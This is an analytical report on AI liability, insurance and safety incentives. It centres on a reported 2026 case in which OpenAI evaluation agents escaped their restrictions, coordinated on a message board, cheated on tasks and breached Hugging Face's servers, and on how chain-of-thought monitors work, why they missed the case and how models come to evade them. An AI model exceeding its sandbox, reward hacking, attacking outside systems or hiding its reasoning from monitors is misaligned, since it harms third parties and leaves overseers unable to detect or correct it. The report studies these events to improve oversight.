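The rule has a similar effect on simplification. If the pump used a short, fixed formula that any expert could check, a claimant would find it harder to argue that the technology made proof excessively difficult. This would help the manufacturer of a safe pump, but the manufacturer of a dangerous one would lose the protection that complexity used to give it. A developer that can't explain how its AI model reached a decision may have trouble rebutting a presumption.

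The Directive also affects controllability. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect was caused by software, or a missing safety update, within its control. A manufacturer that can send updates still has control. A company could give up the ability to send updates to avoid liability for later defects, but it would still be liable for defects that existed at the time of sale and would have lost the cheapest way to correct them.

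### Which countries have adopted it

Each member state had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. By August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia. Another twelve had drafts, and three of those countries (Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands) were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven had taken initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. The delays matter because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country implements it in national law.

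The national laws will also differ. Finland's draft leaves out the development risk defence, which most other countries with published texts have kept. Finland and Sweden use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", so claimants there may obtain a presumption more easily. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) reports that Denmark's draft would let courts order a company to compile new documents from its existing information, while Finland's would not require new material.

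Businesses worry about this variation. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions. The Commission doesn't have to evaluate the Directive until December 2030. The presumptions' effect will depend largely on how readily judges accept that proof is excessively difficult.

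### The CrowdStrike outage and losses outside the Directive

Only individuals can claim under the European Union's Directive, although others, such as an insurer that has already compensated the injured person, can take over that person's claim or bring it on their behalf. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for work, and to data used professionally. Financial loss without any covered damage doesn't qualify, and neither does a breach of privacy or discrimination.

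These limits would exclude most of the losses from one of the largest software failures. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. A new detection rule tried to read a 21st input value when the software supplied only 20, and the error crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike had sent the update to all affected customers at once instead of testing it on a small group first. It withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but many customers had to repair their computers by hand.

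The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at $500 million. A European airline in the same position couldn't claim under the Directive because it is a company, and its stranded passengers couldn't claim if they had lost only time and money. A hospital patient injured as a result of the outage might have a claim.

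Delta's compensation depends instead on its contract and on American law. CrowdStrike said the contract limited its liability to less than $10 million, which is under 2% of Delta's claimed loss. Delta sued in Georgia, arguing that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had tested the update on a single computer. In May 2025 a judge allowed Delta to pursue most of its case, including its gross negligence claim. The ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or how much it owed.

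The Directive prohibits contracts from limiting what a manufacturer owes an injured person. A business customer has to negotiate its own protection, and a small business may be unable to change a large supplier's terms.

### When the loss exceeds the company's assets

The Directive also forbids countries to cap liability, but a company can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if its assets are too small to cover the harm it might cause. Countries may set up funds for victims of insolvent manufacturers, but these funds don't improve a manufacturer's incentives unless its required contributions depend on its risk.

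The $2 million monitoring team in the earlier example halves the 2% yearly risk of a $500 million accident, but saves the owners of a $100 million company only $1 million a year. If the law makes the company insure the full $500 million, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss, the team cuts the yearly premium from $10 million to $5 million, so it is worth hiring.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has the team. If it can't, it charges the same premium either way, and the company saves nothing by hiring the team. Observability therefore matters to the insurer as well as the operator. The amount of cover matters too. With only $50 million of insurance, the team would save $500,000 in premiums and $1 million in expected losses to the owners, which is still less than the team costs.

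The company wouldn't voluntarily buy full cover for a $10 million premium, because its owners' expected loss without insurance is only $2 million a year.

### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can also make companies less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, an effect known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers prevent enough harm to outweigh this effect.

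In Trout's framework, insurers can improve safety only if something is already distorting the company's decisions. The company may be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages it could owe) or expect a government rescue. Its founders may be overconfident, or a race with competitors may leave too little money for safety research. Whether insurers correct the distortion depends on the types of customer, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market.

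Insurers can inspect their customers, charge more for dangerous practices, refuse cover or pay for safety research. But Trout also cites cases in which insurers set premiums too low to win customers, or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information. Insurers have the most potential to improve safety where accidents could be catastrophic and harm people who aren't the company's customers. They have less potential to reduce ordinary product accidents, because customers and liability law already punish the manufacturer.

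For leading AI developers, Trout recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies typically exclude. A single specialist insurer would cover a few major developers, preferably as a mutual they own jointly, much as American nuclear companies own NEIL. The law would bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary, because no outsider would then share the loss or have reason to inspect. A monopoly insurer would not be tempted to win customers with low premiums, but it would also lack the competition that usually keeps premiums down and service good.

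Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. The framework draws on economic theory and case studies from fields such as nuclear power and cybersecurity. Nobody has yet tested it on AI developers. Insurers would have particular trouble pricing catastrophic AI accidents because they have no record of past ones.

Some insurers are becoming more cautious about AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A few specialists sell separate cover, including Armilla, which began offering policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses from underperforming AI tools. With an exclusion, a wealthy company bears more of its own losses, which may make it more careful. If the company doesn't have enough assets to pay damages, the exclusion mostly leaves its victims without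 compensation.

### Who pays for safety in an AI supply chain

An AI product often combines one company's model with another company's application. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how much each company would spend on safety if it cared only about profit.

A single provider rents a language model to several competing firms. They might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. The firms bear the cost of these accidents through fines or lost reputation. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates an access fee, adds safety training of its own and decides how much to sell. Its cost per unit sold is

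c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety data and k is the firm's own. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. The term with b is the cost that more safety data can reduce, β determines how quickly that cost falls, and a is the cost that would remain after perfect training. Unlike a firm's own work, which benefits only that firm, the provider's work benefits every firm.

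Each firm wants a certain level of safety, kₘ, and makes up whatever the provider leaves short:

k = max(0, kₘ − n^ρ)

Suppose there are ten firms, kₘ is 10, ρ is one half and every unit of data costs 1, except that the provider's first unit is free. The industry spends least if the provider collects 25 units. These are worth five units to each firm, and each firm collects five more, so the total cost is 24 + 50 = 74.

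But if the firms pay by subscription and the provider can negotiate only 40% of the savings, it will stop at four units. These are worth two to each firm, and each firm adds eight itself. The total cost rises to 83 for equally safe chatbots. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates its fee separately.

Competition has mixed effects on safety. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But competition also reduces their profits, which can lower the overall level of safety. The provider's reward for safety work increases with the number of firms, and with enough firms, the provider may do so much that the firms do none themselves.

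The best recipient of a subsidy depends on who is already investing in safety. In the example, a small subsidy to the provider would mostly replace the firms' own spending without improving safety, while a subsidy to the firms would improve it. If the firms were investing nothing, only a subsidy to the provider would help. Tsoy finds that fines and minimum standards can also improve safety without public spending, but they reduce profits, and very strict standards could make firms give up AI or drive the provider out of the market.

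Tsoy also considers making the provider liable. If the law only moves some of the firms' existing liability to the provider, safety stays the same, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. Additional liability raises investment if training can prevent most of the harm. Otherwise it may lower investment by making the whole business less profitable.

The result about moving liability assumes that everyone can pay. Under the Directive, someone injured by a defective AI product may be able to claim compensation from the provider as well as the firm if the provider's model made the product defective. That could matter a great deal if the firm is a start-up with few assets.

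The model is also limited because it assumes similar firms, perfect enforcement, and AI that lowers costs too little to drive any firm out of business. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, weak safety rules could backfire and reduce investment. This doesn't happen in Tsoy's model, so the conclusions depend on how the modeller represents costs and bargaining. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, and the model covers only routine errors, not catastrophes.

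## Unmonitored AI agents and the Hugging Face breach

Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm only if someone notices the harm and traces it to the developer. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was the first to detect an intruder in its systems, and it announced the attack on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed an autonomous AI system, but the company did not yet know whose. Four days later OpenAI connected the attack to its own models.

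### What the agents did

OpenAI had been testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, meaning each model worked through its task by operating a computer. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another, but they got around both restrictions, as OpenAI explained in a technical report that August. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack.

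*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The company found no tampering with its public models, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

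Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these 22% made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers by cheating, but their messages show they thought the scoring program would check their methods. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check methods, so the attack did not improve their scores.

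Some agents refused to take part and wrote that the hacking was unethical. Others noted that Hugging Face was outside their task but carried on. Anyone reading this text at the time could easily have recognised an attack.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI had its first warning more than six weeks before the breach.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observes message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Leaders of the later incident response remain unaware of the board's significance |
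| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious network activity, and responders trace it to agents using the board | On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents have overloaded an internal service, which sets off an alert | Staff rebuild the service and block one weakness; evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The next day, OpenAI asks as a customer whether its own data are affected |
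| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff stop the evaluation and connect it to Hugging Face on 20 July |

In May the information existed, but it failed as feedback because it did not reach the people who later needed it. On 27 June it reached people who could have advised stopping the evaluation, but they judged that it could continue. A better monitor might have helped with the first problem, but the second also needed a clear rule for responding to an alarm.

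The July rebuild accidentally wiped the message board, and the agents had a new one within about a day of the restart. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should" have.

The models had been getting much faster feedback than the staff. In reinforcement learning, training rewards a model for completing tasks, and OpenAI later found that this process had sometimes rewarded agents for reaching an answer by breaking out of the intended setup. This behaviour became more common over one of the training runs behind the main model, but OpenAI measured the increase only after the breach.

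### The monitor that was not running

Many AI models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before acting or answering. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read this text on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work. But OpenAI writes that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

OpenAI also says that the monitoring it had deployed by late August, rather than the system it had in July, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. By then, OpenAI had studied the incident and used what it learned to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If the deployed version included those improvements, detecting this incident was an easier test than detecting a new one. METR did not check the claim. It is plausible because the agents described what they were doing so openly, but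 developers can't count on future models' reasoning being as readable. An alert a day early would also have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did in June.

OpenAI says the gap existed because its monitoring had historically concentrated on internal coding and not on research workloads, but it does not explain that choice. It says it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests because they would have hidden what the models could do. This is a good reason not to block an attack on the test's own target, but a monitor that only alerts staff need not affect the result.

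OpenAI's account contains no commercial reason for leaving the evaluations unmonitored, and no documents comparable to Boeing's emails and minutes have come out about this decision. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, but he has not yet proved this in court.

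### What OpenAI and Anthropic paid

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security and safety work. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. Responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI mentions "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

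The new system had a real test on 20 September, when another research model got out of its test environment during training and reached an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. If that is right, observability had improved greatly since July, when OpenAI took eight days to notice, but controllability had not improved as much. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after tightening security and barring internet access.

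Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had started earlier. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Assuming each engineer costs $500,000 a year, three months of the 150 engineers' time would cost about $19 million, not counting the cost of the delayed features.

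Anthropic also froze changes to its production training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. It had been creating these environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% as faulty and reinstated them only after repairs. Like Google's release freeze, this gave staff time to fix problems.

None of this prevented incidents at Anthropic, which disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases. These occurred during tests at an outside evaluator that had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that "what this work missed was evaluations". For most evaluations, the company had only reviewed a sample of records afterwards. It then paused external cyber evaluations, paused higher-risk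 training for several weeks, and built a program that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person.

The spring campaign concentrated on things Anthropic would lose in a break-in, such as its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its customers' data. The evaluations it missed mainly endangered other people's systems. The investment condition would predict this pattern, since the company's private share is larger when its own assets are at risk, but Anthropic does not give that as the reason. It may not have expected an evaluation to go wrong in this way.

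Anthropic also writes that the world would benefit from a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. Companies that paused would then lose less ground to competitors, although Anthropic has an interest in its rivals pausing.

### Whether warnings had become normal

The decision of 27 June resembles what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had found eroded seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights. Because the shuttle had returned safely each time, the erosion came to seem acceptable, until the seals failed in 1986 and seven astronauts died. This can happen without anyone being reckless, and the managers who approved the launch sincerely thought it was safe.

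Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift. They name four causes:

- Pressure to produce forces the people urging caution to prove their case.
- Past success passes for evidence of safety.
- The division of labour keeps warnings away from those with authority.
- Outside overseers lose their independence, or never had much.

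OpenAI's experience in May fits the third cause well but is weaker evidence for the process as a whole. The leaders who handled the July outage can't have grown used to a danger they did not know about, and six weeks is short compared with the years NASA took to accept damaged seals. The on-call staff did know about the message board, but OpenAI doesn't report why they thought the evaluation could continue. An example from Anthropic is closer to what Vaughan described. Its human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which left the faults in place for longer.

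Barkett and colleagues draw on three cases (Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX). Because all three ended in disaster, they admit that they can show how drift works but not how often it leads to an accident. They also concede that evidence of drift, such as a revised safety policy, is also consistent with a company that is learning. This makes their argument hard to refute, but they propose a test. If companies are drifting, each version of their safety policies should be more permissive than the last, with changes that follow competitors' moves, whereas if companies are learning, the policies should change in response to new safety information.

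OpenAI's stricter rules in August count as learning on this test, but they may be weak evidence, because almost any company would tighten its rules after such a public accident. Changes made when there has been no recent accident are more informative. By Anthropic's own account, its freeze in April came before its incidents and reduced its output, so it counts against the argument, at least for that one company. The argument would gain support if companies repeatedly loosened their policies shortly after rivals' releases.

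### What developers have to report

Several laws now require developers of the most advanced models to tell the authorities about serious incidents.

| Law | Models covered | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
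| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, with fines possible since August 2026 | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These deadlines reward fast reporting more than early detection, because a developer that hasn't noticed an incident has nothing to report. The EU law comes closest to requiring developers to look for incidents, since it also makes them track serious incidents and assess their models' risks.

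The definitions also leave gaps. California's definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so the breach probably did not qualify.

Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls and outside auditors. An auditor could find problems that a developer has not looked for. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

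### Whether penalties discourage looking

California sued OpenAI on 16 November under much older and broader law. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* that the state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and that Bonta calls the breach "entirely foreseeable". The warnings of May and June help him argue this. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed the company in August, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

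California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. The complaint mentions more than 80 incidents, not all of them successful attacks. If a court counted each incident as one violation by each defendant, the total would be about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, but the court could count many more violations. The larger threat is that the state also wants the surrender of profits from the practices at issue and a court order changing how OpenAI works, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

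Suppose a developer's agents escape ten times a year. Without monitoring, one of the escapes becomes a breach that costs the developer $30 million once the victim traces it. Monitoring costs $10 million a year and catches all ten escapes before they do harm. If reporting them carries no penalty, the developer saves $20 million by monitoring. A penalty of $2 million per report wipes out that saving, and a higher one makes it cheaper not to monitor. If victims trace only half of such breaches, the developer's expected loss without monitoring falls to $15 million, and any penalty above $500,000 per report makes it cheaper not to monitor.

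Victims may not be able to trace an AI agent's actions to the company responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it, although its investigators found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence and might eventually have identified the company. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised behaviour by its agents. Some of these organisations might never have found out otherwise, and any of them could now have a claim.

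The lawsuit makes disclosure riskier, because Bonta cites problems that OpenAI reported, including agents that could disable monitoring. But he also accuses OpenAI of withholding incidents from the public, alleging that it had disclosed only 27 loss-of-control incidents publicly while telling investigators about more than 80. OpenAI replies that every major AI company faces the same problem and that the suit singles it out. If the court punishes OpenAI for misleading the public, other developers will have a reason to disclose more, but a ruling that relied mainly on the company's own findings would give them a reason to investigate less or keep fewer records.

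Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous, no-fault reporting, modelled on a system in American aviation. In the example, waiving the penalty for reported incidents restores the developer's incentive to monitor, but that incentive is only $5 million if victims trace half the breaches. Adding a $20 million fine for any breach that an outsider traces first would raise it to $15 million. No-fault reporting should not cancel compensation for victims, because cancelling it would reduce the developer's private share.

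### Evaluators inside the company

A developer has less to gain from not monitoring its AI agents if someone independent checks them anyway. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

METR's investigation is an example of what such evaluators can do. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full records of agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back twice and supplied more data when they pointed out gaps. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

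OpenAI chose the dates under review and could remove non-public information from the published version. METR states that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The review did not cover the training incidents in May or OpenAI's handling of the warnings, so the history of missed warnings relies on OpenAI's own account. METR also says that it depends on good relations with developers and worried that a harsh report might stop them from inviting investigators in future. It writes that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but not its main conclusions. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

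METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these investigations could take weeks or months. In October, METR and Redwood published a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

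## The cost of keeping an AI model's reasoning readable

Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face breach largely because OpenAI's agents had written down what they were doing and why. Later models may not leave such a record. Readable reasoning takes extra computation, and a developer that gives it up may be able to sell a more capable or cheaper model.

Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and written reasoning. If the monitor finds a harmful intention in the reasoning, the developer can step in before the system acts, as Delaney, Guest and Araujo explain in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

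### Why models write out their reasoning

Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model passes information through a fixed stack of layers. It can carry a result from the last layers back to the first only by writing it down. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each step of an argument takes ten of them. The model can work through ten steps per token, so for a 30-step argument it has to write down intermediate results at least twice.

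In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), roughly 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations conclude that models need written reasoning for sufficiently hard tasks. People can usually understand this reasoning because models learn to write from human text. The researchers think many of the most severe harms, though not all, would require long reasoning of this kind. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, but this tendency is less dependable.

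The way developers train these models has helped too. Reinforcement learning typically rewards a reasoning model for its final answer and ignores the text that led to it. A model can therefore state a bad intention in its reasoning without losing reward, even if it would lose reward for revealing that intention in its answer. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

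Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile, because ordinary development decisions could end it:

- With much more reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning could drift away from ordinary English, since only the answer counts.
- If a developer trains the reasoning itself, for instance to be shorter or less offensive, it may no longer reflect how the model reached its answer.
- Training the final answers to look good can change the reasoning as well, because the same parts of the network may produce both.
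- New designs could let a model reason at length internally and write nothing.

Shorter reasoning and new designs can also cut costs, so developers have a commercial reason to adopt them.

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to agree on ways to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany a model), and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, if monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. They would accept a small loss of monitorability if it made the model much better behaved. They also warn that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety, since the harmful reasoning may have happened inside the network.

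### The monitorability tax

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some, researchers change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to a problem, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In others, they set maths problems that have only a few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. The rest test whether the monitor can predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

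The main score, G-mean², multiplies the share of cases of the targeted behavior that the monitor flags by the share of other cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work.

OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the model's written reasoning than when they could see only its actions and outputs. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor.

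OpenAI then trained a family of models, the largest using about 100 times as much computation as the smallest, and applied reinforcement learning to all of them on the same maths, science and coding tasks. A larger model does more computation per token, so it may need to write less to reach the same answer. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at length could match the ability of a larger one reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor.

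The smaller model used more computation in total, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. It also uses the term for a small loss of ability. If a developer has extra computation available, letting the larger model reason for longer gives slightly better answers than switching to the smaller one, but the smaller one is much easier to monitor.

OpenAI gives no general figure for the tax. The numbers below are invented to show how it could arise.

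| | Larger model, brief reasoning | Smaller model, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost per 1,000 tokens | 1 cent | 0.25 cents |
| Cost per answer | 1 cent | 2 cents |
| Tokens per second | 100 | 200 |
| Time per answer | 10 seconds | 40 seconds |

At a million answers a day, the smaller model costs an extra $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year. A large developer could easily afford that, but its customers would also wait four times as long. Someone chatting with the model would notice the delay, while a company that leaves an agent to work overnight might not care. OpenAI's study did not account for waiting time, so it may leave out a large part of the commercial cost.

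The study is also limited because OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could distort the comparison. The medium-sized model did not fit the trend. OpenAI measured ability on the same kinds of task it had used in training, so if smaller models cope worse with unfamiliar work, the tax is higher than OpenAI measured. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability in two of its large training runs, but two runs are too few to predict what happens with much more training.

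Follow-up questions might reduce what developers give up to keep a model's reasoning readable. A developer can ask a model afterwards whether it did anything questionable, then read its reasoning before the reply. In OpenAI's early tests, this made models easier to monitor, especially when they had first reasoned only briefly. It requires extra computation only for the answers the developer decides to check. But because the questions come after an agent has acted, they can't prevent damage it has already done.

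### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and acknowledged that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. The system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper, said in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) that Astra could apparently solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head".

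OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Astra may well be both better behaved and harder to monitor, but poorer monitoring makes good behaviour harder to confirm. If the flags depended partly on written reasoning, there could be fewer of them partly because the monitor missed some misbehaviour. But the evidence of weaker monitoring came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. These tests don't show how often Astra would do so unprompted.

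A dispute over Astra's design had reached the business press two days before Constantin (2026) pointed out, in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, that people on both sides of the argument had written the 2025 warning. The Information, a technology publication, had reported that Astra used recurrent depth, a technique in which a model passes information through some of its layers several times before writing the next token. If the 100-layer model in the earlier example ran through all its layers three times, it could complete the 30-step argument without writing down any intermediate results.

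Kahn (2026) writes in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that recurrent depth can make a model considerably cheaper to run but moves part of its reasoning out of natural language. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report about Astra was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. *Caution*, an opinion column in Mint, accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of deciding that the commercial advantage was worth the risk.

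OpenAI disputed the reporting. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who is another author of the 2025 paper, and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the model's reasoning readable. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons unrelated to the architecture. OpenAI conceded that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but said this was unintentional, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

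*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three other reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers often have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improvements in pretraining (the first stage of training, on large amounts of data) let them do more without writing anything.

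Outsiders can't settle the dispute until OpenAI publishes more about Astra's design, as Pachocki has promised it will. If he is right, banning recurrent depth would not be enough to keep reasoning readable, because developers could still lose readability by building better models. OpenAI researchers including Pachocki conclude in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

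### Why two developers might both give it up

Pachocki wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", according to Semafor. Several experts in Kahn's article also worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each earn a profit of 10 when both keep their models' reasoning readable. A developer that drops readability saves 1 in computing costs, but its expected losses from accidents rise by 2. If only one developer drops readability, it also takes customers worth 3 from the other. The table gives A's profit first and B's second.

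| | B keeps readability | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps readability | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| A drops it | 12, 7 | 9, 9 |

If developer B keeps its model's reasoning readable, developer A earns 12 by dropping readability and 10 by keeping it. If B drops it, A earns 9 by dropping it too and 7 by keeping it. A therefore earns more by dropping readability either way, and so does B. When both drop it, neither gains customers, and each earns 9 instead of the 10 it would have earned if both had kept it. If each decision to drop readability also causes an expected 5 in harm to outsiders, the developers together lose 2 and everyone else loses 10, compared with both keeping it.

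Both developers would benefit from an agreement to keep their models' reasoning readable, but breaking it would still raise a developer's payoff by 2 unless the other could find out and respond.

Developers release new models repeatedly, so they do have chances to respond. Suppose each keeps readability until the other drops it and then drops it for good. A developer that breaks the agreement gains 2 once and loses 1 in every later round. If it values the next round's profit at a fraction δ of the current one's, keeping readability pays when

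2 < δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ)

which means that δ must be more than two-thirds. If an early lead makes the first gain 4, δ must be more than four-fifths. 80,000 Hours, in a podcast episode on slowing AI development, expects leads to become more valuable in this way as AI systems do more of the research. A rival could then make several months' progress while another company paused for one.

OpenAI already has a conditional rule about safeguards in general. In a 2025 update to its safety framework, it said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection, according to 80,000 Hours. Such a clause could deter a rival that expects to lose its advantage once OpenAI responds. It could also give OpenAI a reason to lower its standards after someone else does, which would remove the protection when the danger is greatest.

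Conditional rules also make mistakes about other developers harmful. If B wrongly believes that A has dropped readability, B may drop its own, which gives A a real reason to do the same. This makes Pachocki's warning about confused reporting plausible, though the warning also served OpenAI's interest in playing down the story. Developers could avoid some of these mistakes by letting an independent auditor check their claims.

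Real developers don't always act on such payoffs. OpenAI paused its largest training run that summer, even though its rivals could use the time to catch up. There are also more than two developers, so an agreement between the market leaders might only create an opportunity for a third company.

### What customers or a penalty could change

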